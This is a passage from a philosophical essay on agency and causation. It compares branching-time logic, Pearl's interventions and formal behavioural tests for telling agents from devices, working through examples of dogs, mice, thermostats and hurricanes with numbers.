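| 3 | Stay | Biscuit | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Stay | No biscuit | No | No | Yes |

If history 1 happens, the dog's choice leaves histories 1 and 2 open. The dog is standing in both but not in histories 3 or 4, so it sees to it that it is standing. It does not see to it that it gets a biscuit, because it gets none in history 2. The owner does see to that, because her choice leaves histories 1 and 3 open and the dog gets a biscuit in both. In the deliberative version, neither sees to it that the floor is solid, because it is solid in all four histories.

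The table also meets the logic's requirement that agents choosing at the same moment choose independently. Whatever the dog chooses, both of the owner's choices remain possible, and vice versa.

In Belnap and Perloff's original version, the choice comes before its result, so an action has a definite starting point. The dog's presence in the kitchen at one minute past six is its own doing if an earlier choice by the dog guaranteed it, and if things could have turned out otherwise when the dog made that choice. But if the dog could still have turned round in the hall, its choice on the rug guaranteed only that it got up, and a later choice, perhaps at the kitchen door, guaranteed its arrival. A walk with many chances to turn back has no single starting choice that guarantees the whole walk. Steward likewise thinks that an action must stay open until it is finished.

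### Why the futures have to be open

The example requires more than one history to pass through six o'clock. If determinism is true, only one does, so the dog has only one group to choose from, and that group contains only one history. Under the simpler truth condition, the dog then sees to it that everything true is true, including the result of a football match in another country. The dog sees to nothing under the deliberative condition, because there is no other history in which anything is different.

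Belnap accepted that the logic needs an open future. His 2001 book with Perloff and Ming Xu is titled *Facing the Future: Agents and Choices in Our Indeterminist World*. The dog's choice can still have prior causes. The rustle may have made the dog much more likely to get up. But nothing before six can have settled the choice, since all four histories have the same past.

A determinist could still use the logic by taking the tree's moment at six to stand for a rough description, such as "the dog is dozing and a bag rustles", instead of the exact state of the world. Many exact states fit that description, and they can lead to different futures even if each allows only one. The table then shows what depends on the dog, given what somebody in the house could know. It no longer implies that the dog could have stayed on the rug with every nerve cell in the same state, which is what Steward wants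 to claim.

### Seeing the dog walk and making it walk

Pearl's theory represents causes with causal graphs and doesn't need an open future. Mayrhofer and Waldmann mention that Pearl called the arrows in these graphs "mechanism placeholders", meaning that an arrow can stand for a mechanism without describing it. A single arrow from the rustle to the walk can therefore stand for the physiologist's whole account, from the eardrum to the leg muscles.

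An intervention sets a variable from outside the causal graph. To work out its effects, Pearl deletes every arrow that points into that variable and keeps the rest. The predicted effects can differ greatly from what we would expect if we had only observed the variable at that value.

Suppose that in the evening the dog sometimes walks to the front door because it hears its owner arriving. There are three variables: whether the owner arrives, whether the dog walks to the door, and whether the door opens. One arrow runs from the owner's arrival to the walk and another from the arrival to the opening of the door. No arrow connects the walk and the door, because the dog can't work the handle. With invented numbers:

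- The owner arrives with probability 0.2.
- The dog walks to the door with probability 0.9 if the owner arrives and 0.1 if not.
- The door opens with probability 0.95 if the owner arrives and 0.05 if not, whatever the dog does.

Over 1,000 evenings, the owner arrives on 200. The dog walks to the door on 180 of those evenings and on 80 of the other 800, for a total of 260. The door opens on 171 of the 180 evenings when the owner has arrived and the dog walks, and on 4 of the 80 when the dog walks but the owner has not arrived. So if we see the dog walk to the door, the probability that the door opens is 175/260, or about 0.67. If we see the dog stay put, the probability is only about 0.07.

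Suppose instead that a child makes the dog walk to the door every evening by throwing a sausage there. We delete the arrow from the owner's arrival to the walk, because the dog now goes whether or not the owner is coming. The owner still arrives on 200 of the 1,000 evenings. The door opens on 190 of those evenings and on 40 of the other 800. The probability that the door opens is therefore 230/1,000, or 0.23, the same as it would be if the child kept the dog on the rug every evening.

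In symbols, Pearl writes the second case with a "do":

P(door opens | dog walks) ≈ 0.67

P(door opens | do(dog walks)) = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23

The walk is good evidence that the door will open, but it doesn't help to open it.

Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021), in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, summarise the philosopher James Woodward's conditions on an intervention. It must take complete control of the cause, so the sausage has to be irresistible. It must also remove any correlation between cause and effect that does not come from the intervention itself. The child therefore must not wait until he hears the owner's car, because then the walk would again be a sign that she was home. He also must not open the door himself while he is there.

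After the intervention, no arrow points to the walk, so it has no earlier cause within the graph. This is the closest thing in Pearl's theory to an initiating cause. But the dog counts as a starting point only when somebody else is controlling it. If it gets up because it has heard its owner, people would say that it went of its own accord, but the arrow to the walk stays in place.

The starting point also depends on where the modeller stops adding causes. We could add the sausage to the graph, with an arrow to the walk, and then the child, with an arrow to the sausage. The owner's arrival has no arrows pointing to it in the original graph only because we left out her train. A cause with no arrows pointing to it comes first in the graph, but it may have earlier causes that the graph leaves out.

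### Agents before causes

Pearl and Woodward take causal relations to be objective features of the world, and they define an intervention without mentioning agents. Peter Menzies and Huw Price took a different view in 1993. As Evans and colleagues explain, they held that our idea of cause depends on our ability to intervene as agents, much as our idea of colour depends on how we see.

If they are right, we can't also define an agent as something that can start causal chains, because we would be explaining each concept by the other. Hobbs and Gordon's axioms avoid this circularity because they define neither "agent" nor "cause".

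Woodward objects that Menzies and Price make causation too dependent on human beings. Evans and colleagues reply by describing a minimal agent that isn't human. It has an energy source that keeps it out of equilibrium with its surroundings. The outside world does work on its sensors, and its actuators do work on the outside world. A learning machine models the correlations between the sensors and actuators, and from these the agent can form ideas about what causes what.

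A dog has all these parts, in its ears, muscles and brain. The model therefore partly describes what has to be inside an agent, which the other theories leave out. But Evans and colleagues describe an actuator as a device "controlled by the agent", so readers would need more help to identify an actuator unless they already knew which parts of the world belonged to the agent and what control was.

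### Treating one's own choice as an intervention

The difference between seeing and doing matters to anyone who has to decide what to do. Suppose the dog could do the arithmetic and wanted the front door to open. The door opens on 67 per cent of the evenings when the dog walks there and on only 7 per cent of the others, so the dog might conclude that it should go. If it thought of its walk as an intervention, it would expect the same 23 per cent chance of the door opening either way, and wanting the door to open would give it no reason to go.

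Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, suggest that people imagine interventions of this kind when they make deliberate decisions. They explain that when someone brings about an event by intervening, the event is not evidence of its normal causes. For example, the child who threw the sausage can't tell from the dog's walk whether the owner is home.

Hagmayer and Sloman (2009), in *Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions*, tested the idea in four experiments. In the first two, people made choices according to the causal structure of the situation rather than the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the last two, they treated choices and interventions similarly. People therefore seem to ignore at least some of the causes of their own choice when they decide what to do.

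This resembles the idea that an agent starts a causal chain, but it is a way of working out consequences and doesn't require a belief about where choices come from. A woman deciding whether to take an umbrella can ignore the reasons for her choice while she works out whether she will get wet. If a friend later asks why she took it, she can say it was because of the forecast.

People do not always reason this way. Hagmayer and Sloman also discuss faulty causal inferences, including self-deception. For example, a man might run up the stairs to convince himself that his heart is sound, although doing so for that reason does not make it sound. Sloman (2014), in *Causal Models and Intervention in Counterfactual Reasoning, Decision Making, and Judgment*, reports a similar pattern when people think about what might have been. They generally do not treat an imagined effect as evidence for its causes,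 except when doing so is needed to keep a statement true.

These findings concern people's own choices, and people treat a dog's choices differently. Someone upstairs who hears a dog walking to the front door will probably conclude that the owner is home. She treats the walk as evidence of its cause, so she keeps the arrow from the owner's arrival to the walk. She can still say that the dog went to the door. She regards the dog as an agent in the sense of Hobbs and Gordon's theory, but she does not regard its walk as an intervention in Pearl's sense.

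Even one's own choices may not be exactly like interventions. Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* that the word "intervene" makes the comparison look too easy. We naturally say that someone with a genuine choice is free to intervene on what she does. But in the technical sense an intervention is a separate event that sets the act, and there may be no such event. For example, a dog can get up without anyone throwing a sausage to make it do so. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, also ask what would justify treating actions as interventions. They start with models that give the chances of each outcome for each action, without further causal assumptions, and look for symmetries that would justify adding such assumptions.

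A further difficulty is that, even if every choice is an intervention, an agent can sometimes learn from her choice about things it does not affect, contrary to the usual assumption about interventions. Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that this can happen when the agent already has evidence about the results of her choice. Suppose a lamp comes on if either of two people presses a button, and one of them somehow knows it will come on at six. If she decides not to press her button, she can conclude that the other person will press his, although her decision has no effect on him. Evidence of this sort, which Stern calls "exotic evidence", is rare.

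### A door in the dog's place

The theories place quite different demands on what comes before an agent's act:

| Theory | What can come before the act | What the modeller has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and Gordon | Sufficient causes, weaker causes or none | Which things are agents and what they will |
| Seeing to it that | Influences, but nothing that settles the choice | Which things are agents and what choices they have |
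| Pearl, without an intervention | Whatever causes the arrows show | The variables, arrows and probabilities |
| Pearl, with an intervention | No cause within the graph, though there may be causes outside it | The same, and which variable to set |

In each case the modeller decides in advance which thing is the agent. In Hobbs and Gordon's theory, for example, we can assume that a kitchen door swinging shut in a draught is an agent and that it willed its closing. The steps we used for the dog then prove that the door caused the closing, and no axiom in the causality chapter rules out these assumptions.

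In their 2010 paper, Hobbs and Gordon observe that people often attribute agency to trees, volcanoes and hurricanes, and say that people can view anything as a planner if it seems to use causes as a means to some end. This suggests what a door lacks, since a door banging in the wind does not usually seem to have a goal. But the remark is about how things look to people, and Hobbs and Gordon do not turn it into an axiom.

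Someone who thinks the effects of draughts are determined might say that the door fails the test in Belnap's logic, because the moving air left it only one possible future. But a radium atom passes if its decay is a matter of chance. At a given moment, the histories divide into those in which the atom decays at once and those in which it does not. If it decays, it has seen to it that it decays, by the same truth condition that applied to the dog. Whoever applies the logic therefore has to specify that the dog's alternatives are choices and the atom's are not.

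Pearl's rule doesn't distinguish the dog from the door either, since we can wedge the door shut and delete the arrow from the draught, just as we deleted the arrow from the owner's arrival. To detect agents with causal graphs, as *Discovering Agents* does, we need to add a test of how the thing behaves.

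## Telling agents from devices by their behaviour

In a formal theory, a kitchen door can be an agent if the modeller says it is. Several philosophers and computer scientists have instead tried to identify agents by their behaviour. They accept that a mechanism produces every movement of a dog or a door, and look for patterns that distinguish agents from devices. Describing something as a device means giving a fixed rule from its inputs to its outputs without mentioning a goal.

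### Predicting by goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished ways people predict what things will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats it "as if it were a rational agent", works out what it should believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. A dog's owner does this when she rustles a bag and waits for the dog to appear. Dennett held that anything people can predict reliably and in detail this way really has beliefs and goals.

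People can treat anything as an agent or as a device, but one stance often works better. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses Dennett's examples of a falling stone and a thermostat. Newtonian physics directly predicts the parabola that the stone follows, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. The thermostat is a borderline case because describing it as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") takes about as many words as describing it as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting").

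The third example is the go program AlphaGo, which contains a network that can play well just by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, and it is much shorter to say that the network wants to win. The intentional stance can therefore be as tempting for a purely reactive system as for one that plans.

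Dennett's view seems to make agency depend on what the observer doesn't know. A dog owner thinks about what her dog wants because she can't calculate what its nerve cells will do. A physicist who could calculate everything would predict each of the dog's movements without considering what it wants. The dog would then be an agent for the owner but not for the physicist.

Dennett answered this in "True Believers" (1981) with a story about Martians who can predict everything on earth from physics. They predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements and had the same effect on the market. Dennett said that Martians who failed to see this would be missing a real pattern. He was relying on what Heider called equifinality.

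In "Real Patterns" (1991) he added a test that doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. Suppose that for 1,000 days somebody puts a dog's bowl in one of eight spots at random and records where the dog goes. Each entry takes three bits (answers to yes-or-no questions), so the whole record takes 3,000. If the dog went to the bowl on 900 days and to a random wrong spot on the other 100, someone who knows where the bowl was need only record the exceptions, which takes about 750 bits. The physicist could shorten her record by the same amount.

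This is a good answer to the charge of ignorance, because how much the record can be shortened is a fact about where the dog went. But it doesn't show that the pattern has anything to do with goals, since Newton's laws also shorten a record of where the planets have been. Anyone who wants to call the dog an agent still needs a reason to prefer a description that mentions a goal.

### Comparing goals with rules

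Orseau and his colleagues turned the choice between descriptions into a calculation:

1. List the possible device rules and give each a weight. Work out how probable each rule makes the observed behaviour, and take the weighted average. Call this *D*.
2. Do the same for a list of possible goals, assuming that an agent usually takes one of the best actions for its goal but sometimes makes a mistake. Call this average *A*.
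3. Start with an even chance that the system is an agent or a device, and use Bayes' rule to update it:

P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

They tried this on a simulated triangle that an experimenter steered around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. A device's next move could depend only on its last move and on what was in the cell just ahead. Even so, there were 24 situations with four possible moves in each, which allows about 280 trillion different rules. Converted into odds, the results were:

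| What the triangle did | Verdict | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | At least 30 million to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | Agent | About 700 trillion to 1 |
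| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The roundabout route to the blue balloon was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route to the magenta one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon made up for the wasted steps.

The change of balloon shows how much the observer's conclusion depends on which kinds of agent they consider. The odds in the table are for agents that may occasionally switch goals. If agents had to keep one goal throughout, the same path would favour a device by about a trillion to 1.

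The calculation classified the random triangle as a device only because its sole options were agent and device. Neither description predicted the triangle's moves well, but the device rules did slightly better.

The balloon experiments also limited what a device could sense. Their list of devices did not include a triangle that reacted to a distant balloon the way a moth reacts to a lamp.

### Three days and eight spots

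Suppose somebody puts the bowl in a random one of eight spots on each of three days, and the dog goes to it each time. If the dog seeks the bowl, it goes to the right spot with probability 0.9 each day, so the probability of three correct visits is 0.9³, or 0.729. If it picks a spot at random, the probability is (1/8)³, or about 0.002. The evidence therefore favours "seeks the bowl" by about 373 to 1.

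Now add the device rule "follow the smell". The smell comes from the bowl, so this rule also gives the right spot a probability of 0.9 each day. How strongly the three visits favour a goal now depends on which device rules the observer considers and how she weights them:

| Device rules considered | Odds in favour of "seeks the bowl" |
|---|---|
| A random choice only | 373 to 1 |
| "Follow the smell" and 99 rules that do no better than chance, all with equal weight | 79 to 1 |
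| "Follow the smell" and a random choice, with equal weight | 2 to 1 |
| "Follow the smell" only | 1 to 1 |

The dog behaved identically in every row. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge, so they call their definition of agency relative.

An experimenter could test the two descriptions against each other by using a fan to blow the smell towards an empty spot while leaving the bowl in plain view. If the dog walks to the empty spot, the smell rule has made the better prediction. If it walks to the bowl, the goal has, although the rule "follow the smell unless you can see the bowl" would have predicted that too.

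One way to stop people from patching the rule forever is to give longer rules less weight. Orseau and colleagues use a version from information theory in which each extra bit in a rule's description halves its starting weight, so a rule that is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the shorter rule's weight. As the dog copes with fans, shut doors and laundry baskets, the device rule needs more exceptions, while "seeks the bowl" stays the same length.

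But a device rule can also be "work out the quickest way to the bowl and take it". This is still a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, and it needs no list of exceptions. Orseau and colleagues recognise that once a device rule contains a general program for pursuing goals, describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that program to the description, however long anybody watches. They suggest also penalising rules that take a long time to compute. Goals then need their own penalty, because otherwise everything might look like an agent. The observer has to choose the penalties, since the dog's behaviour doesn't settle them.

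### Whether the behaviour would adapt

The fan experiment changes something in the world to see what the dog does. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and five colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, uses similar changes to define an agent. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (the rule by which it chooses its actions) if its actions had different effects.

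Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It steps left or right, and there may be cheese in the square where it ends up. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slides the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. An ordinary causal graph of this has two arrows:

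choice → position → whether it gets the cheese

Kenton and colleagues then add a *mechanism variable* for each of these three variables, which fixes how that variable depends on its causes. For the mouse's position, it is how slippery the ice is; for getting the cheese, it is how often the cheese is on the right; and for the choice, it is the mouse's policy. Unlike a physiologist's mechanism, these mechanism variables don't describe parts and their activities. The mouse's policy, for instance, could come from any arrangement of nerve cells that leads to the same choices.

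Stepping right gives the mouse a 70 per cent chance of the cheese (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), so a mouse that wants cheese should step right. If the ice or the cheese changes, the best choice can change too:

| Chance of going where it meant to | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it steps right | Chance of cheese if it steps left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
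| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

The test uses interventions, but now the experimenter applies them to the mechanism variables:

1. Change the ice and keep the cheese the same. If the mouse's policy changes, draw an arrow from the ice to the policy. Then do the same with the cheese.
2. Arrange things so that the mouse's position makes no difference to whether it gets cheese, and change the ice again. The mouse now has no reason to adapt, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
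3. Arrange things so that the mouse's choice makes no difference to its position, and change the cheese again. If the policy no longer responds, it had been responding because of what the choice could achieve.

A mouse that behaves this way has made a decision, and its goal is the cheese. In a causal chain with no agent, changing how one link works doesn't change how the others work, so the experimenter draws no arrows between mechanism variables.

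The new arrows run from what happens after the choice to the rule for making it, but this isn't backward causation, because the mouse has to learn about the ice before it can adjust its rule. Kenton and colleagues suppose that the experimenter puts the mouse in the same situation repeatedly and waits for its behaviour to settle. A change that she makes only once, after the mouse has settled on a rule, doesn't count, because the mouse had no chance to adapt to it.

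The proof that this procedure finds the right graph assumes that agents always choose the best option. Without strong assumptions like this one, the procedure can mislabel other things as decisions. A real mouse might fail the test because it is slow to learn or frightened of the ice, so a failure is weaker evidence than a pass.

### The rock and the thermostat

Suppose a rock gets stuck in a pipe and is exactly the right size to stop the water. Kenton and colleagues say that the rock is not an agent, even though somebody might describe it as trying to block the pipe. Their reason is that if the pipe had been wider, the rock would have been the same size and the water would have flowed past.

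Kenton and colleagues use the rock against Orseau's definition, which they think may count it as an agent because the calculation considers only what a system actually does. The objection is weak here, because "stay put" is a very short device rule. AlphaGo's network shows the difference between the definitions more clearly. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a strong case for taking the intentional stance. But if somebody reversed the rules of go so that the player with less territory won, the trained network would go on making the moves that used to win, so it isn't an agent by Kenton's definition.

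A thermostat fails for the same reason. Suppose somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built the thermostat to switch the heater on when the room was warm. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same about most systems trained by trial and error. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy stops changing once training ends.

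Including the designers in the system therefore changes the verdict on the same thermostat. The verdict on the rock can change in the same way. If a plumber chose it to fit the pipe, she would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together pass the test.

Kenton and colleagues think this is an insight, not a fault, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. That reasonably explains why a thermostat does something useful, but it is a less convincing reason to call the larger system an agent, since the designers were already agents and do all the adapting.

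The difficulty also affects dogs. When a vet taps the tendon below a dog's knee, the leg kicks, and the dog can't learn to do otherwise. But natural selection would have produced a different reflex if kicking had affected the dog's ancestors differently. By the reasoning that makes the thermostat and its designers together an agent, the reflex and its evolution are together an agent too. If we leave evolution out, the reflex fails the test. The dog's walk to the kitchen still passes, because most dogs would go to the garden within a few weeks if biscuits began to appear only there.

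The experimenter also has to decide how long to wait. A dog needs some days to adapt, a firm may need months to change its prices, and a species needs thousands of generations. The definition sets no time limit, so anyone who uses it has to specify both the system and how long it has to adapt. Once both are specified, the answer for the thermostat is clear.

The answer also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If she leaves the cheese out of the graph, the method labels the mouse's position as its goal. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that any definition of agency will have some such dependence. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) still adopts a version of the definition, because the definition concerns what a system does and not what, if anything, it experiences.

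### Whether a machine's states can be beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look inside the system. They assume that we already know its internal states and how these change, and they ask whether anyone can consistently read the states as beliefs and the outputs as sensible actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the hidden state of the world changes from step to step and the decision-maker gets only clues about it. A machine passes if there is some POMDP for which two things are true:

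- Each internal state stands for a set of probabilities about the hidden state, and these change exactly as Bayes' rule requires when a new input arrives.
- The machine's output is always the best action given those probabilities.

One of their examples is a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1. It gives output 1 when the number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. If the number is 0.5 and the machine receives input 1, its fixed rule changes the number to 0.648.

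Now read the number as the probability that something hidden is in condition A, not condition B. In the matching POMDP, a machine that is evenly unsure and gives output 2 should expect condition A next with probability 0.45. Input 1 arrives 90 per cent of the time in condition A and 40 per cent of the time in condition B. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of condition A:

(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

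The match holds for every number and input, and the mathematician Sondik had already shown that switching outputs at 0.1188 is the best policy for this problem. So we can interpret the machine as having beliefs and a goal, even though a short formula describes everything it does.

Biehl and Virgo require the machine's beliefs to be consistent but not correct, so a machine can pass their test even if its picture of its surroundings is very wrong and the hidden conditions don't exist. This seems right, because a dog that goes to the kitchen for a bowl that is no longer there is still looking for it. Biehl and Virgo also leave out the process that created the machine, so unlike Kenton and colleagues, they don't need to decide whether to count the designers.

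Biehl and Virgo's definition is very demanding. It requires exact use of Bayes' rule, so it excludes anything that only approximates the rule, as dogs probably do. They present it as one example of a precise definition and say that other kinds of agent may exist. They also apply the word "agent" to the machine together with a particular reading of it, so if two readings fit the same machine, it counts as two agents.

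### Why almost anything has a goal in theory

Later work shows more clearly how easily a system can pass a test of this kind. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) consider an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs. The observer may attribute any goal and any beliefs to the system, as long as its behaviour would give it the best possible chance of reaching the goal if the beliefs were true. They prove that every system can be given at least one goal and set of beliefs that meet this condition.

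Some of these readings are trivial. For example, we can say that a stone wants something that will happen whatever it does. Anything the stone does then serves that goal equally well, so its behaviour counts as perfect.

McGregor and colleagues prove that if we try to exclude trivial readings by requiring that the goal and beliefs make the system's behaviour the *only* best one, the systems that qualify are exactly the deterministic ones, whose outputs never depend on chance. Tossing a coin between two actions is never the only best policy, because whenever it is a best policy, always taking one of those actions is just as good. The requirement would therefore admit a stone that obeys Newton's laws and exclude a dog whose departure from the rug depends partly on random activity in its brain.

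There are exceptions when an agent has limited abilities. Suppose a driver needs to take the second of two identical exits to get home but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. His best policy is to turn off at each exit with probability one half, which gets him home a quarter of the time.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the same three authors question whether anyone can, even in principle, separate agents from non-agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. Their theorems support this doubt if any goal is allowed. The theorems count less against a calculation like Orseau's, which gives contrived goals less weight, but then the result depends heavily on the weights. McGregor and colleagues don't see it as a defect that the same behaviour can be read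 in many ways. Like Dennett, they treat the intentional stance as something an observer may choose to take.

### Degrees, ranges and policy generators

If everything has some goal in theory, it may be more useful to measure how well a particular goal predicts a system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines such a measure, partly in response to Kenton's definition, which gives only a yes or no answer and requires somebody to label the mechanism variables by hand.

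To use the measure, we choose a goal and imagine agents that pursue it with every possible level of skill but are otherwise as random as they can be. We then find the one that best predicts the system, and calculate how much better it does than a random guess. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-matching agent also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and the mouse's score is:

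0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score reflects how unlikely the result is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign for such cases.

The thermostat has two options, on and off, and if it always picks the one that brings the room closer to the setting, it gets the maximum score of 0.69 on this measure without any help from its designers. The rock's score depends on what we decide its options are. If staying put is its only option, it cannot score above 0. If we treat its size as a choice between fitting the pipe and not fitting, it scores 0.69 for always fitting.

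*General agents contain world models* (2025) instead defines an agent by how many goals it can pursue. Given a goal, the agent must achieve it nearly as often as the best possible policy would. If the permitted failure rate is 10 per cent and the best possible policy would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. This requirement covers goals up to a chosen depth, roughly the number of stages they involve. A thermostat with a dial can pursue many goals in this sense, one for each temperature, but they are all of the same simple kind. A yes-or-no test for a single goal would miss this difference between a thermostat and a dog.

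*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) gives a sharper working definition, which excludes any system with a fixed policy, such as a robot that follows a preset path. An agent has to generate its policy while running, in pursuit of a goal. This definition classifies the thermostat and AlphaGo's network as Kenton and colleagues do. But a program that generates policies is itself a fixed program, just as "work out the quickest way to the bowl and take it" is a fixed rule. To apply the definition, we have to know which part of the system is the policy and which part generates it, and two systems could behave identically even if only one has parts that divide this way.

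Computer scientists and mathematicians have not agreed on definitions to replace these. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the subject, treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work still to be done.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone can't show which systems are agents, because the best poker player at the table may lose through bad luck, and systems that behave alike can work very differently inside. It also uses the thermostat to show the limits of defining agency by behaviour. Kenton and colleagues can partly answer the point about luck, because they consider what a system would do in other circumstances as well as what it did. But they can't answer the point about inner workings, because a system that adapts by looking up instructions in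 an enormous list would pass their test as easily as one that understands what has changed.

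## Measuring how much of an action comes from inside

If two systems can behave alike and only one of them is an agent, we have to look inside them to tell which. Several researchers have tried to say what to look for. They accept that a dog's walk has a long causal history, and ask what the dog contributes to the walk that its surroundings do not. Unlike Chisholm or Steward, they don't require an action to lack sufficient causes.

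### A bird on the wind

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, start from a loose description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, in particular surroundings, according to a goal or norm. They turn this into three conditions:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without an observer to draw the line.
- Asymmetry: the system is the active source of its interactions with its surroundings.
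- Normativity: these interactions can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself.

Some things meet only some of the conditions. A gas in a container has no boundary of its own, because the container holds it together. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten gets something it needs, but the cat does the warming. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremor, but the tremor isn't aimed at anything. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all the conditions, and a dog that goes to the kitchen for a biscuit presumably does too.

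Of these conditions, asymmetry is the closest to the everyday idea that agents start things, but it is hard to define exactly. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider whether the source of an interaction is whatever supplies the energy for it. A dog that walks to the kitchen passes this test easily. A gliding bird is also going somewhere, but it fails because the wind carries it and the bird only makes small adjustments to its wings.

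They then consider measuring statistically whether changes in the system tend to come before changes in its surroundings and help to predict them. With this method, it would be hard to distinguish somebody who dives off a cliff from somebody who falls off it. Except for a split second at the edge, gravity and the air move both bodies in much the same way, so a researcher would need a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls to detect a difference.

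Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for something weaker than causing the movement, which they call modulation. An agent changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. With *S* for the state of the agent, *E* for the state of its surroundings and *Q* for those conditions, they write:

rate of change of *S* = *F*(*S*, *E*), given *Q*

rate of change of *E* = *G*(*S*, *E*), given *Q*

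change in *p* = *H*(*S*), for a limited time

*F*, *G* and *H* are rules that differ from case to case, and *p* stands for the conditions in *Q* that the agent can change. The equations for *S* and *E* treat the agent and its surroundings alike, since each affects the other. Only the equation for *p* treats them differently. The diver's muscles push her off the edge, which replaces solid ground with free fall, and gravity then pulls her down. The same push in the middle of a field would have moved her very little.

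This handles the bird and the diver, but it also covers many other cases. A gust that blows a walker off the cliff changes the conditions just as much as a dive does. Barandiaran and colleagues answer that surroundings do this only by accident, whereas an agent does it systematically and repeatedly. But a river that wears away its banks keeps changing the conditions that determine its course. Asymmetry in this weak form doesn't distinguish agents from other things, so the definition has to rely mostly on its other requirements.

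The full definition includes them. An agent is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one of the others, supports at least one of the others, and would run down without the others. The network needs certain things from its surroundings, and it adjusts its interactions with those surroundings in ways that help keep some of its own processes going. A dog's heart, lungs and muscles form such a network, and walking to food helps maintain it.

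The hurricane that did well on Potter and Mitchell's criteria nearly passes here too. Its winds and the vapour and heat that drive them would each die out without the others, and stronger winds evaporate more water, which feeds the storm. Barandiaran and colleagues could exclude it because they expect an agent to compensate when something threatens it. A bacterium swims away from poison, but a hurricane that drifts over cold water just weakens. This requirement doesn't depend on ancestors or learning, so the copy of the dog that formed by chance would be an agent immediately.

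Dogs also do things that don't help to keep them alive. A dog that steals a bar of chocolate is surely acting, although chocolate is poisonous to dogs. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by counting habits and patterns of brain activity as networks that can maintain themselves, so the theft could sustain a habit while harming the body. But this makes it harder to deny that a tremor is an action, because if the tremor comes from nerve activity that keeps itself going, it seems to have a norm of its own too.

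The 2009 definition did not base agency on a special kind of causation. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, however, Barandiaran (2025) argues that self-maintaining systems ground a specific form of causality that characterises agents, in which norms take the place of laws.

### One bit and three rules

The case of the diver suggests that no statistic will identify every action. A statistic might still show how far a system depends on its surroundings from moment to moment. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed one, which they called tentative. It measures how much a system's present state tells us about its next state, over and above what we could learn from the history of its surroundings:

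autonomy = *H*(next state, given the surroundings) − *H*(next state, given the surroundings and the present state)

Here *H* is uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and something we already know has 0.

Suppose that a system consists of one part, which is either on or off, and that we don't know how it started. Its surroundings also switch on or off at random at every step. The part might follow any of these rules:

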